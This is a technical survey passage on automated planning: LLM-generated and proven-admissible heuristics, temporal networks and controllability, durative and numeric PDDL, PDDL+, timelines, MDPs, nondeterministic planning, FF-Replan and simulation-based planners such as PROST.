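The heuristics above work for any domain, but they don't capture facts that are obvious to a person, such as the need for one spanner per nut. Experts can write better heuristics for a single domain, and now so can language models. Corrêa and colleagues asked a model for 25 Python heuristics per domain and kept the one that did best on training problems. Meneguzzi and colleagues used much the same method for task hierarchies.

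They tested the method on eight domains, with problems far larger than those used for training. In the blocks world, the largest training problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488. With heuristics written by the model DeepSeek R1, greedy search solved 373 of 720 problems, compared with 243 for FF's heuristic in the same planner. In Spanner, it solved 70 of 90 problems, compared with 30 for FF's heuristic. FF's heuristic solved more problems in two domains, Floortile (10 to 4) and Sokoban (31 to 30). Generating all the study's heuristics, using several models, cost about $7.

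Later work made better use of failed attempts. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) asked the model for heuristics that let the planner reach a goal by always moving to a state with a lower estimate. When a candidate failed, they showed the model the state where the planner got stuck. The model needed an average of 3.4 candidates per domain instead of 25. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman applied LLM-generated heuristics to problems written as ordinary program code, including some that are hard to express in PDDL.

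Gestrin and Seipp had language models evolve heuristics that work for any domain. The best solved 368 of their 720 problems, compared with 352 for the best of 19 existing heuristics. They chose that heuristic by its results on the test problems, so its lead is less certain than it looks. It is also a variant of FF's heuristic, which the models had evidently memorised, with an added penalty when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same variable, one sign that the relaxation is hiding a conflict.

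### Proving that a heuristic never overestimates

None of these programs is guaranteed to be admissible, so A\* may return suboptimal plans when it uses them. Phung and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model choose only the patterns for pattern databases. Poorly chosen patterns give weak estimates, but the estimates are still admissible. Their heuristics matched or beat the best of five alternatives in four of seven domains.

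LeanPlan, which Pereira and colleagues released in October 2026, lets the model write any heuristic, as long as it also proves the heuristic admissible. The model writes both in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. The proof applies to the code that the planner runs and covers problems of any size, provided they meet assumptions that the planner checks before searching.

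Proving admissibility directly would require reasoning about every possible plan. LeanPlan instead uses two simpler conditions. The estimate must be zero in every goal state, and it must be *consistent*, which means that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost:

```
h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s')     if action a leads from s to s'
```

Together they imply admissibility. If a plan has ten actions of cost one, the estimate can fall by at most ten from start to goal. It is zero at the goal, so it was at most ten at the start.

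One of the generated heuristics is for a lift that takes passengers to their floors. It is 2*W* + *R* + *F*, where *W* is the number of passengers still waiting and *R* the number riding. *F* is the number of floors where someone still has to get on or off, not counting the lift's current floor. In the following example, the lift starts on floor 1 and a passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3:

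| Action | *W* | *R* | *F* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| move to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| passenger boards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| move to floor 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| passenger leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No action can lower the estimate by more than one. A move reaches at most one required floor. Boarding turns a waiting passenger, who counts twice, into a riding one, who counts once, and leaving removes a riding passenger. Neither of these two actions also reduces *F*, because both happen on the current floor, which *F* already excludes.

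The estimate can still be too low. If the lift is on floor 1, and one passenger wants to go from floor 1 to floor 2 while another wants to go from floor 2 to floor 1, the estimate is five. The true cost is six, because the lift has to come back to floor 1, and *F* doesn't count that floor while the lift is there.

A heuristic that always returns zero is also admissible, so an automatic check tested whether each heuristic was useful. It accepted a heuristic only if the planner using it solved at least as many training problems as Scorpion and expanded fewer states on the problems both solved. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in all 13 domains, taking about 70 minutes and $17 per domain.

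With five minutes per problem, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 problems from ten competition domains, compared with 221 for Scorpion. It also solved 67 of 270 problems from three new domains, compared with 51. The new domains were not public before the experiments, so the model can't have learned heuristics for them from its training data.

In each set, a single domain accounts for most of LeanPlan's lead. In Spanner, LeanPlan solved 72 problems and Scorpion 30, because LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners are left. Without Spanner, LeanPlan's competition total is 209 and Scorpion's is 191. Among the new domains, LeanPlan has a clear lead only in one about arranging the computation on a quantum computer, where it solved 22 problems and Scorpion 7. Scorpion did better in four of the competition domains, including the lift domain, where it solved 40 problems and LeanPlan 37. LeanPlan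 has a broader advantage on large problems. Of the 595 competition problems with more objects than any training problem in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13.

The assumptions behind a proof can also exclude legitimate problems. In a new domain about moving water between tanks, LeanPlan rejected three test problems because they violated its proof's assumptions, and Scorpion solved one of them.

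## Adding time, concurrency and resources

A classical plan orders actions but doesn't give them times. It can place "drive to the office" before "put down the parcel", but it can't express that the drive takes 40 minutes, that the parcel must arrive by noon, that a second robot can load while the first drives, or that the battery lasts for only two trips. Temporal planners handle time, concurrency and resources by combining planning and scheduling in a single process (*Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty*, 2019).

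### Simple temporal networks

The standard tool for reasoning about times is the *simple temporal network*, which Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991) described in *Temporal constraint networks*. Its variables are time points, such as the start or end of an action. Each constraint sets an upper limit on the difference between two of them, so a range takes two constraints. Suppose a vehicle needs 20 to 30 minutes to warm up and then 40 to 60 minutes to drive to its destination, and it has to arrive within 70 minutes. If S is the start of the warm-up, D the departure and A the arrival, the constraints are:

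```
D − S ≤ 30      S − D ≤ −20      warm-up takes 20 to 30
A − D ≤ 60      D − A ≤ −40      drive takes 40 to 60
A − S ≤ 70                       deadline
```

These constraints form a *distance graph*. Each time point is a node, and a constraint Y − X ≤ c becomes an arrow from X to Y with length c. The total length of a path is an upper limit on the time from its first point to its last. The path from D to S to A has length −20 + 70 = 50, so A − D is at most 50. This tightens the original limit of 60 and leaves 40 to 50 minutes for the drive. The shortest paths between all pairs of points give the tightest range for each pair, and a program can compute them in polynomial time.

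A deadline of 55 minutes is impossible because the cycle from S to A to D and back to S would have length 55 − 40 − 20 = −5. Adding its three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −5, which no schedule can satisfy. In general, a network is consistent exactly when its distance graph has no cycle of negative length. Without such a cycle, setting each time point to its shortest distance from S gives a valid schedule, because the shortest distance to Y is never more than the shortest distance to X plus the length of the arrow from X to Y. With the 70-minute deadline, the vehicle leaves at minute 30 and arrives at minute 70 under this schedule, which are the latest possible times.

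Dechter and colleagues also proved that a program can fix the times one by one, in any order, without having to revise any, as long as it respects the tightened ranges. For example, if the vehicle leaves at minute 25, it can still arrive at any time from minute 65 to minute 70. This suits a robot that has to choose some of its times while it is acting.

Allowing alternative time ranges makes the problem much harder. In one example, a commuter travels either by car, which takes 30 to 40 minutes, or by bus, which takes at least 60. Each choice splits the problem into separate simple networks, so ten choices with two options each can produce 1,024 networks to check.

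### When the outside world sets the duration

The calculation above assumes the planner can choose how long the drive takes. If traffic determines it, the result is misleading. The network with the 70-minute deadline is consistent because a short drive meets the deadline, but a 60-minute drive ends at minute 80 at the earliest, so the planner cannot guarantee arrival by minute 70. An 80-minute deadline is safe if the warm-up takes no more than 20 minutes.

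Vidal and Fargier (1997), in *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, therefore replaced consistency with *controllability*. A network is controllable if the agent can choose the times under its control so that all constraints hold, whatever durations the outside world produces. There are three versions, which differ in what the agent knows when it chooses. Suppose the vehicle leaves at minute 20, so that it arrives between minutes 60 and 80, and a worker has to unload it:

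- *Strong* controllability means that one fixed schedule works in every case. If the worker only has to be at the dock before the vehicle arrives, coming at minute 55 is always early enough.
- *Dynamic* controllability means that the agent can succeed by reacting to what has happened so far. If unloading has to begin within five minutes of the arrival, no fixed time works, but the worker can wait for the vehicle.
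- *Weak* controllability means that a suitable schedule exists for each case, but the agent may have to know the durations in advance to choose it. This applies if the worker has to set out 10 to 15 minutes before the vehicle arrives.

A robot that watches its own progress usually needs dynamic controllability. This can be checked in polynomial time for simple temporal networks with uncertain durations. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) cites a proof that checking is PSPACE-complete when observations during execution determine which constraints apply.

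A manager who can't control the durations may still be able to extend the deadline. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) sets each factory job's deadline at its shortest possible total time plus a margin that is the same for every job. The smallest safe margin is the largest difference between any job's longest and shortest total times. For the vehicle, with the warm-up held to 20 minutes, the margin is 20 minutes, which moves the deadline from 60 to 80 minutes. The margin has to cover the case where every task in a job takes as long as possible, so it grows quickly for jobs with many uncertain tasks.

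### Actions with a duration

A temporal network checks the timing of actions that have already been chosen. To choose them, a planner needs a model that includes durations. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003), an extension of PDDL designed for the 2002 planning competition, adds numbers and *durative actions*. Each condition of a durative action must hold at the start, at the end or throughout ("over all"), and each effect occurs at the start or at the end.

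A dark cellar with a blown fuse is a common example. In this version, a match burns for eight seconds and mending the fuse takes five:

```
(:durative-action light-match
  :parameters (?m - match)
  :duration   (= ?duration 8)
  :condition  (at start (unused ?m))
  :effect     (and (at start (not (unused ?m)))
                   (at start (light))
                   (at end (not (light)))))

(:durative-action mend-fuse
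  :parameters (?f - fuse)
  :duration   (= ?duration 5)
  :condition  (and (at start (hand-free))
                   (over all (light)))
  :effect     (and (at start (not (hand-free)))
                   (at end (hand-free))
                   (at end (mended ?f))))
```

A match burns for eight seconds and repairing a fuse takes five, so the repair has to start within three seconds of lighting the match. One match isn't enough for two fuses, because the worker has only one free hand and must do the repairs one after the other, which takes ten seconds. The temporal network for a plan that uses one match for both repairs has a cycle of length 8 − 5 − 5 = −2, and a negative cycle means that no schedule satisfies the constraints.

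"Over all" excludes the two endpoints. While a crane loads a truck, the truck has to stay in place, but it may drive off at the moment the loading ends. But Fox and Long's "no moving targets" rule forbids two actions from using the same fact or number at the same instant if one of them is changing it, so the planner has to leave a small gap between them. In reality nobody can time two actions exactly, so a plan that depends on a fact at the instant it changes may fail.

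Small differences in the labels can change what a plan may do. In Fox and Long's loading action, the crane grips the cargo at the start and must be holding it at the end, but not throughout. They chose this deliberately so that the planner can use the crane for something else in between. A modeler who wants the crane to keep its grip has to add an "over all" condition.

### Required concurrency

In most delivery problems, doing two things at once only saves time. But a worker who needs the light of a match to mend a fuse has to mend it while the match is burning. In *When is Temporal Planning Really Temporal?*, Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues (2007) say a problem has *required concurrency* if every plan that solves it has overlapping actions. They found that many temporal planners couldn't handle such problems reliably and that no competition problem had ever tested this ability.

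Some planners used a language that couldn't express problems that require actions to overlap. In TGP's language, for example, an action's preconditions must hold for its whole duration and its effects occur only at the end. Any plan with overlapping actions can then be turned into a sequence. The action that ends last can be postponed until all the others have finished. Its preconditions still hold, because in the original plan they held right up to its end, when the other actions had already had their effects. Repeating this step for the remaining actions removes every overlap. A planner for such a language can therefore ignore time, solve a STRIPS problem, and afterwards start each action as early as possible.

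Cushing and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A subset of PDDL2.1 can express required concurrency exactly when it allows actions with a *temporal gap*. An action has a temporal gap if its conditions and effects do not all occur at a single moment. Lighting a match has such a gap, because the light comes on at the start and goes out at the end.

Other planners accepted the full language but considered too few starting times. An action could start at any of infinitely many moments, so *decision-epoch* planners try only a few, typically those at which another action starts or ends. Such planners won the competition's temporal track in 2002, 2004 and 2006. They may solve the fuse problem, since the repair can start as soon as the match is lit. But suppose the task is to photograph the cellar with a camera whose timer runs for eight seconds, using a single match that burns for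 five. Someone has to light the match between three and eight seconds after starting the timer, when nothing else starts or ends. A decision-epoch planner tries lighting it only when the timer starts or ends, so it never tries a time that works.

The remedy is to leave the times open during the search. The planner decides only the order of the starts and ends: start the timer, light the match, take the photograph, let the match go out. It keeps the times in a simple temporal network, which here gives a range of three to eight seconds. The planner abandons any ordering that produces a negative cycle. *FAPE* (2020), which introduces a constraint-based planner of the same name, notes that forward planners of this kind are complete for PDDL2.1, so they don't miss plans because of the starting times they choose. They can still use heuristics that ignore delete effects.

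Fahiem Bacchus, who developed TLPlan, thought PDDL2.1's labels were more elaborate than necessary. In *The Power of Modeling* (2003), he pointed out that TLPlan had no "at end" or "over all" conditions, but he had still been able to model every domain in the 2002 competition. However, Cushing and colleagues found that those domains contained no problem that needed overlapping actions. Bacchus's experience therefore shows that the extra conditions were unnecessary for the competition, but it is weaker evidence about spacecraft or factories.

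### Fuel, energy and other quantities

A classical model can represent fuel as a few levels, such as "full", "half" and "empty", while PDDL2.1 uses numbers. A driving action can require at least 35 units of fuel and subtract 35 from the tank. The user can also specify what the planner should minimise or maximise, such as twice the car's fuel use plus the truck's. Fox and Long warn that a careless choice can leave a problem without a best plan. If the planner must maximise the remaining fuel and can refuel without limit, it can always improve a plan by refuelling once more.

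A basic durative action can change a number only at its start or end, but a rover uses energy gradually while it digs and gains it gradually while it recharges. Fox and Long recommend a cautious model that subtracts energy at the start of an action and adds it at the end. Suppose a rover has 20 units of energy, digging uses 25, and an hour of recharging adds 30. In reality the rover could start digging after ten minutes of recharging, when it has 25 units, but in the model it has to wait the full hour. This rules out some good plans, but no plan depends on energy the rover doesn't have yet. If the battery has a maximum charge, the modeler also has to track its free space, which recharging takes up at the start and digging frees only at the end.

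PDDL2.1 also allows numbers to change continuously during an action, which some problems need. If an aircraft refuels in mid-air, its fuel on landing depends on when it refuels. An action that updates the fuel level only at the end of the flight can't represent this. The 2002 competition left out continuous effects because planners couldn't yet handle them.

Numbers also make planning much harder in theory. Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that planning with them is undecidable even when actions only add or subtract constants and conditions only compare numbers with zero. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) explain why in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*. A program with two counters, which it can increase, decrease and test for zero, can simulate any Turing machine. Any such program can be written as a planning problem in which two numeric variables hold the counters, ordinary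 facts record which line of the program comes next, and the goal is for the program to stop. No procedure can always tell whether such a program stops, so none can always tell whether a plan exists.

In 2023, researchers showed that the problem is undecidable with just two numeric variables and one true-or-false fact. Helal and Lakemeyer proved that it is decidable without the fact. The two variables define a point on a plane, and the actions' conditions divide the plane into finitely many regions. The same actions apply throughout each region, so Helal and Lakemeyer's algorithm can represent infinitely many reachable points as a few evenly spaced series.

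The undecidability proof depends on counters that can grow without limit. A tank that holds at most 100 whole units has only 101 levels, so in principle a planner could search all the states. In practice, the number of combinations is the more immediate difficulty, and some planners avoid search by learning a general strategy for a domain. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) tested one such system, Moose, on 360 numeric problems about ferries, lifts, transport and the game Minecraft. Moose solved all of them, while two search-based configurations solved 197 and 262. Moose needs training problems for each domain, and they help only if the domain has a strategy that carries over to larger problems.

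### Processes and events

Some changes start or continue without any decision by the agent. PDDL+, a further extension by Fox and Long, divides change into three kinds. *Actions* are instantaneous and under the planner's control. *Processes* change numbers continuously while their conditions hold. *Events* happen immediately when their conditions become true. When someone fills a tank, opening or closing the tap is an action, the rising water is a process and an overflow is an event.

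Many PDDL+ planners advance time in fixed steps, and they can miss valid plans if the steps are too long. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the tap supplies 3 litres a minute, and the goal is to have at least 8 litres without an overflow. With one-minute steps, the planner can close the tap after three minutes, at 9 litres. With five-minute steps, the tank overflows before the planner can close the tap, so the planner finds no plan. Very short steps avoid this error but make the search longer.

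Durative actions are a special case of this scheme, and *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (Micheli, Scala and Valentini, 2026) shows how to translate them into it. Lighting the match becomes an action that turns on the light and sets a clock to zero. A process advances the clock, and an event turns the light off after eight seconds. Another event marks the plan as failed if the light goes out before the repair is finished. The paper proves that the translation never admits an invalid plan and that it keeps every valid plan if the time step is short enough.

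They then compared ENHSP, a PDDL+ planner working on the translated problems, with six planners that handle durative actions directly. The test had 20 problems from each of four domains that require concurrency, and each planner had 30 minutes per problem:

| Planner | Match and fuse | Factory | Plant watering | Sailing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENHSP, weighted A\* | 12 | 19 | 16 | 20 | 67 |
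| ARIES | 20 | 18 | 15 | 6 | 59 |
| ENHSP, greedy search | 7 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 58 |
| TAMER | 7 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 42 |
| OPTIC | 9 | unsupported | 20 | 7 | 36 |
| TFLAP | 20 | unsupported | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Patty | 4 | unsupported | 13 | 2 | 19 |
| NextFLAP | 2 | unsupported | 0 | 7 | 9 |

Surprisingly, a translation can compete with planners built for temporal planning, but its lead over ARIES comes entirely from the sailing domain, in which a boat has to rescue people before a deadline. Without that domain, ARIES is ahead by 53 to 47. Micheli and colleagues introduced both the sailing and watering domains themselves. The table also shows that temporal planners still perform unevenly across domains. TFLAP solved every match problem but no watering problem, although both domains require actions to overlap.

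When one of these planners finds no plan, the reason is often unclear. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, notes that planning with both continuous and discrete change is undecidable in general, so a failed search doesn't show that no plan exists. Sarwar partly addresses this by examining everything the system could reach within a fixed bound, which can rule out plans up to that bound. For problems with durative actions, *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) presents a formally verified checker for confirming that a problem has no plan. Sometimes a much simpler test is enough. In the same experiments, OPTIC identified 101 factory problems as unsolvable before searching, because no robot had enough charge to move.

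### Timelines

Space agencies have often used a different representation, which describes each part of a system by its history over time. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000) explain it in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, using the planner that flew on Deep Space 1. Each part of the spacecraft has a *timeline*, divided into intervals called *tokens*:

```
engine      | idle          | thrust towards B | idle          |
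attitude    | turn A to B | point at B           | turn B to C |
```

The model doesn't distinguish between actions and facts. Thrusting, for instance, is both something the engine does and a condition that has to last. Rules called *compatibilities* specify which tokens must come before, after or during others. Thrusting towards B must happen while the spacecraft points at B, and pointing at B must follow a turn towards B. If the goal is to thrust, the planner adds a token for it, then one for pointing, then one for the turn. A partial-order planner supports open conditions in a similar way, but here a finished timeline has no gaps, so the engine needs a token even when it is idle.

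The start and end of each token are variables in a network of constraints. The planner can leave these times as ranges, so the executive can adjust them if a turn takes longer than expected. The same scheme covers resources such as power. Several tokens can draw power at once, and the planner checks that their combined demand never exceeds the supply. Goals can include deadlines and conditions that must hold for some time, which suits a spacecraft whose engine, camera and antenna work in parallel. However, Jónsson and colleagues had to add programmed search guidance to make their planner fast enough to use in flight.

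Forward search is often faster than building a plan out of constraints. *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) compares FAPE with Temporal Fast Downward, a version of Fast Downward for durative actions. Temporal Fast Downward solved 98 per cent of the problems within 20 seconds each and was faster on all 42 problems that both planners solved. FAPE's plans had fewer steps (a median of 39 against 57) but usually took longer to carry out. A plan with more actions can finish sooner if more of them overlap.

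A planner for a team or a robot with several arms needs to measure time rather than count actions. *BiPOP* (2026) combines a language model with the planner Temporal Fast Downward to control a two-armed robot, and counts actions that the arms perform together as a single step. The planner has one second to look for shorter plans for serving fruit or water, and 25 seconds for stacking blocks.

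## Adding uncertainty: chance outcomes and hidden states

In a simple temporal network, a late vehicle changes when the worker unloads it, but not what the worker does. If an action has several possible outcomes, the agent may have to respond differently to each. A driver with a spare tyre should change a tyre only after getting a flat, and no fixed sequence of actions can express that condition.

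The driver needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. For this reason, the 2004 contest described in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) had planners choose actions one at a time instead of submitting plans. Each planner connected to a simulator, received the current state, sent back one action and received the next state. Because even the best policy can fail by chance, each planner had 30 attempts at every problem.

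### Markov decision processes

The standard model of chance outcomes is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions with costs, and a probability P(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. Younes and a colleague extended PDDL for the 2004 competition so that an effect can carry a probability. For example, a stiff door handle that works a quarter of the time has this effect:

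```
(probabilistic 0.25 (door-open))
```

In the remaining three quarters of cases, nothing changes.

Suppose the delivery robot is in the corridor in front of a closed office door. Trying the stiff handle takes one minute. Fetching a caretaker, who always gets the door open, takes three. Driving through the open door takes one more minute and reaches the goal. The *value* V(s) of a state is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

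```
V(s) = 0                                                 if s is a goal state
V(s) = min over a of [ c(a) + sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) · V(s') ]    otherwise
```

*Value iteration* solves this equation by starting with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly computing the right-hand side from the previous round's values. The open door gets its correct value, one minute, in the first round. The closed door takes longer:

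| Round | Try the handle | Fetch the caretaker | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 4 | 3.31 |
| 5 | 3.73 | 4 | 3.73 |
| 6 | 4.05 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.25 | 4 | 4 |

In round 3, for example, trying the handle takes one minute, plus a quarter of the open door's value (1) and three quarters of the closed door's previous value (2), for a total of 2.75 minutes. After *n* rounds, the value is the lowest expected time for the next *n* actions. The handle seems quick at first because the early rounds cover too few actions to include many of the failed attempts. From round 6 on, the caretaker is the better choice. Trying the handle until it works would take five minutes on average, four for the handle and one for the drive.

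Every round updates every state, and a model with 30 facts can have over a billion states. *mGPT* (Bonet and Geffner, 2011) describes a planner that concentrates its updates on the states its current policy can reach. It takes its first estimates from a simplified problem in which the agent can choose the outcome of each action. For the closed door, this estimate is two minutes, because the robot can choose for the handle to work at once. The estimate is admissible because choosing outcomes can't make the best expected time longer.

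Minimising expected cost only makes sense if the agent can always reach the goal. If the agent may get stuck in a dead end, a planner can instead maximise either total reward or the probability of reaching the goal. Planners that maximise reward often use a *discount factor* slightly below one, which makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total finite even if the process never ends.

### Outcomes without probabilities

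An engineer can often list what might happen without knowing how likely it is. In *fully observable nondeterministic* (FOND) planning, each action has a set of possible outcomes with no probabilities, and the agent always sees which one occurred. There are three main kinds of solution:

- A *weak* policy reaches the goal if the outcomes are favourable. Taking a road that may end in a crash is an example.
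- A *strong* policy reaches the goal whatever the outcomes. Fetching the caretaker is part of such a policy.
- A *strong cyclic* policy may repeat itself, but the goal stays reachable from every state it can lead to. Trying the handle until it works is strong cyclic.

A strong cyclic policy is certain to succeed only under a fairness assumption: if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often (*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, 2026). A locked door violates this assumption because the handle will never work, however often the robot tries it.

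A planner can find a strong policy by working backwards from the goal states, which form layer 0. Each later layer adds the states in which some action has all its possible outcomes in earlier layers. For the robot, layer 1 adds the state where the door is open, and layer 2 adds the state where it is closed, with "fetch the caretaker" as the action. Trying the handle doesn't qualify, because one of its outcomes leaves the door closed. The layers can contain exponentially many states, and finding a strong policy is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

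*FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) makes the layers smaller. In its notation, preconditions and goals never require a fact to be false. So if a state has a strong policy, it still has one when more facts are true, and the planner stores only the smallest sets of facts that are enough to guarantee a strong policy. If there are 20 facts and the goal requires two of them, one stored set covers all 262,144 goal states. FONDANT solved at least as many problems as earlier planners in every domain tested. It was slower on small and medium-sized problems but faster on large ones.

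FONDANT also covers problems with no strong policy. A *best-effort* policy, which always exists, follows a strong policy wherever there is one and otherwise follows a weak one for as long as the goal is still reachable. No other policy does at least as well against every possible behaviour of the world and better against some.

### FF-Replan

Most entrants in the 2004 competition were MDP solvers, but the winner ignored probabilities once it had simplified the problem. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how their program worked:

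1. Replace each action with a deterministic one that always has the most likely outcome.
2. Use the classical planner FF to find a plan.
3. Follow the plan until an action has an unexpected result.
4. Call FF again from the state that resulted.

*Determinization* turns a problem with chance into one without it. A later version of FF-Replan uses all possible outcomes instead of only the most likely one, turning each into a separate action, as if the agent could choose what happens.

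The competition suited this method. Of its 20 problems, 14 were about stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where a slip costs time but does no lasting damage. FF-Replan solved 12 of these in all 30 attempts, while mGPT, the runner-up, solved five. The remaining six problems gave a different picture. The table shows how many of the 30 attempts reached the goal:

| Problem | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, all outcomes | mGPT |
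|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Filing documents | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Driving with few spare tyres | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| The same drive with a costly rescue service | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with disks that may get lost | 0 | 11 | not attempted |
| Air travel | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the air travel problem, boarding has only a one-in-20 chance of finishing at each step. The competition version's model keeps only the most likely outcome, which is that nothing happens, so boarding never finishes and no plan exists. Including all outcomes in the model fixes this.

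Replanning doesn't help with the tyres, because each move causes a flat with probability 0.15 and a car with a flat and no spare is stuck. FF-Replan takes the shortest route, which has nine moves and no spares, so it succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, or about 0.23. This matches its seven successes in 30 attempts. Younes and colleagues calculated that the best policy, which takes detours to collect spares, succeeds with probability 0.57. FF-Replan doesn't take these detours because its model either leaves out flats or lets the planner choose whether they happen.

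### Which problems need probabilities?

FF-Replan's victory led some to suggest that replanning might be enough for probabilistic planning in general. In response, *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiébaux, 2007) worked out when it isn't enough.

Suppose a short road reaches the goal in one step but ends in a crash half the time, while a safe road always reaches it in three steps. If FF-Replan can choose among all possible outcomes when it plans, its shortest plan is to take the short road and not crash. It therefore reaches the goal only half the time, because no new plan can reach the goal after a crash. But if a failed attempt returned the car to the start, the short road would take two steps on average, and FF-Replan's choice would be correct.

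According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), Little and Thiébaux call a problem "probabilistically interesting" if it meets three conditions: there is more than one way to the goal, the agent's choices affect which one it takes, and the agent can reduce its risk of reaching a dead end without giving up on the goal. The blocks problems where a block may slip have no dead ends, so they fail the last condition.

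Their simplest example is a climber stuck on a roof. Climbing down alone carries a 40 per cent risk of a fatal fall, but if the climber calls for help, someone will certainly bring a ladder. Both versions of FF-Replan have the climber climb down alone. Determinization can find the right answer if each outcome is given a cost equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. A successful climb then has a cost of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, while calling for help has a cost of 0.

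Adding these costs corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan is the single most likely path to the goal. That path can be a bad choice. For example, one action might reach the goal half the time and otherwise end in a crash, while a second action leads with equal probability to one of four places, from each of which the goal is certain. The most likely single path uses the first action, because its probability is 0.5 and each path through the second action has probability 0.25, even though the second action always succeeds.

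These conditions identify problems where determinization loses important information, but they don't guarantee that another planner will do better. On the 2006 competition problems, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan, tested outside the official contest, had the highest success rate in five of nine domains. Three of those five had dead ends. Yoon and colleagues attribute this mainly to speed, since the MDP methods couldn't scale to the larger problems. They also found that many of the tyre problems could be solved without choosing the route carefully. The results therefore reflect easy test problems and slow competing planners as well as the strength of replanning.

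Yoon and colleagues suggested two repairs. In *hindsight optimization*, the planner draws many random futures, finds a plan for each as if it knew that future in advance, and takes the most common first action. This can still choose badly. If taking the short road ends in a crash 40 per cent of the time, it is the quickest way in the other 60 per cent of futures, so the planner chooses it. *Policy rollout* instead simulates each possible first action many times, lets FF-Replan continue from there, and averages the results, so the short road's average includes the crashes. A prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 version of the exploding blocks.

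Classical planners can also produce policies with guarantees if they replan in advance. PRP and its successor PR2, by Christian Muise and colleagues, find a plan for the all-outcomes version, work out which other states the plan's actions could lead to, and plan again from those states. They continue until the policy covers every outcome, and discard actions that risk a dead end. Aminof and colleagues describe PR2 as the fastest of the earlier strong planners in practice.

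### Simulating before each action

Later competitions included more problems of the kind Little and Thiébaux had described, and in 2011 they switched to a new language, RDDL (Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language). PPDDL, the 2004 extension of PDDL, allows only one action at a time, and all chance comes from that action. In RDDL, each state variable instead has a rule for how it changes. In a wildfire problem, for example, any patch of forest may catch fire from its neighbours, whatever the agent does. If 100 patches are at risk, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible next states, too many to turn each into a separate action.

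A planner can still sample such a model by simulating what might happen next. The best-known method, UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), runs many simulations from the current state and records the results in a search tree. Each simulation has to balance actions that have done well against actions it has rarely tried. In state *s*, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of:

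```
average reward of a in s  +  C · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )
```

N(s) is the number of earlier simulations that passed through *s*, and N(s, a) is the number that chose *a* there. The constant C determines how much the method explores. Suppose C is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through *s*. One action has averaged 0.6 over 80 attempts, and another has averaged 0.5 over 20. Their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the next simulation tries the second action. After a few seconds of simulation, the planner takes the action that looks best, observes the real outcome and starts again.

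PROST, by Thomas Keller and Patrick Eyerich, won the 2011 and 2014 competitions with a version of UCT. It limits how far ahead it searches, skips actions that can't make a difference and detects some dead ends. Like FF-Replan, it uses a determinized problem, but only to get initial estimates, not to choose actions directly.

Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024), in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*, compared PROST with two newer planners that optimise a sequence of actions and replan after each step. GurobiPlan replaces random quantities with their averages and passes the problem to a commercial optimiser. JaxPlan samples them and improves the actions gradually by following gradients, as in the training of neural networks. A score of 1 equals the best planner's result on each problem, and a score of 0 is no better than acting randomly or doing nothing. These are average scores for four of the domains,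 with five seconds per decision:

| Domain | GurobiPlan | JaxPlan | PROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (risky shortcuts) | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Triangle Tireworld (flat tyres) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Academic Advising (course prerequisites) | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Wildfire | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The first two rows support Little and Thiébaux, since planners that ignore chance still do badly where the agent has to avoid dead ends. Academic Advising shows a weakness of simulation. A student has to pass certain courses, and working back from these to their prerequisites is easier than finding the prerequisites by trying courses at random.

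The 2023 competition moved to problems with continuous quantities, such as heating and power generation. Although 29 competitors signed up, the organisers could evaluate only one planner, DiSProD, so its win is weak evidence of how methods compare. In Gimelfarb and colleagues' later tests, JaxPlan generally did better than DiSProD on these problems when it could replan after every step.

### Plans that work without looking

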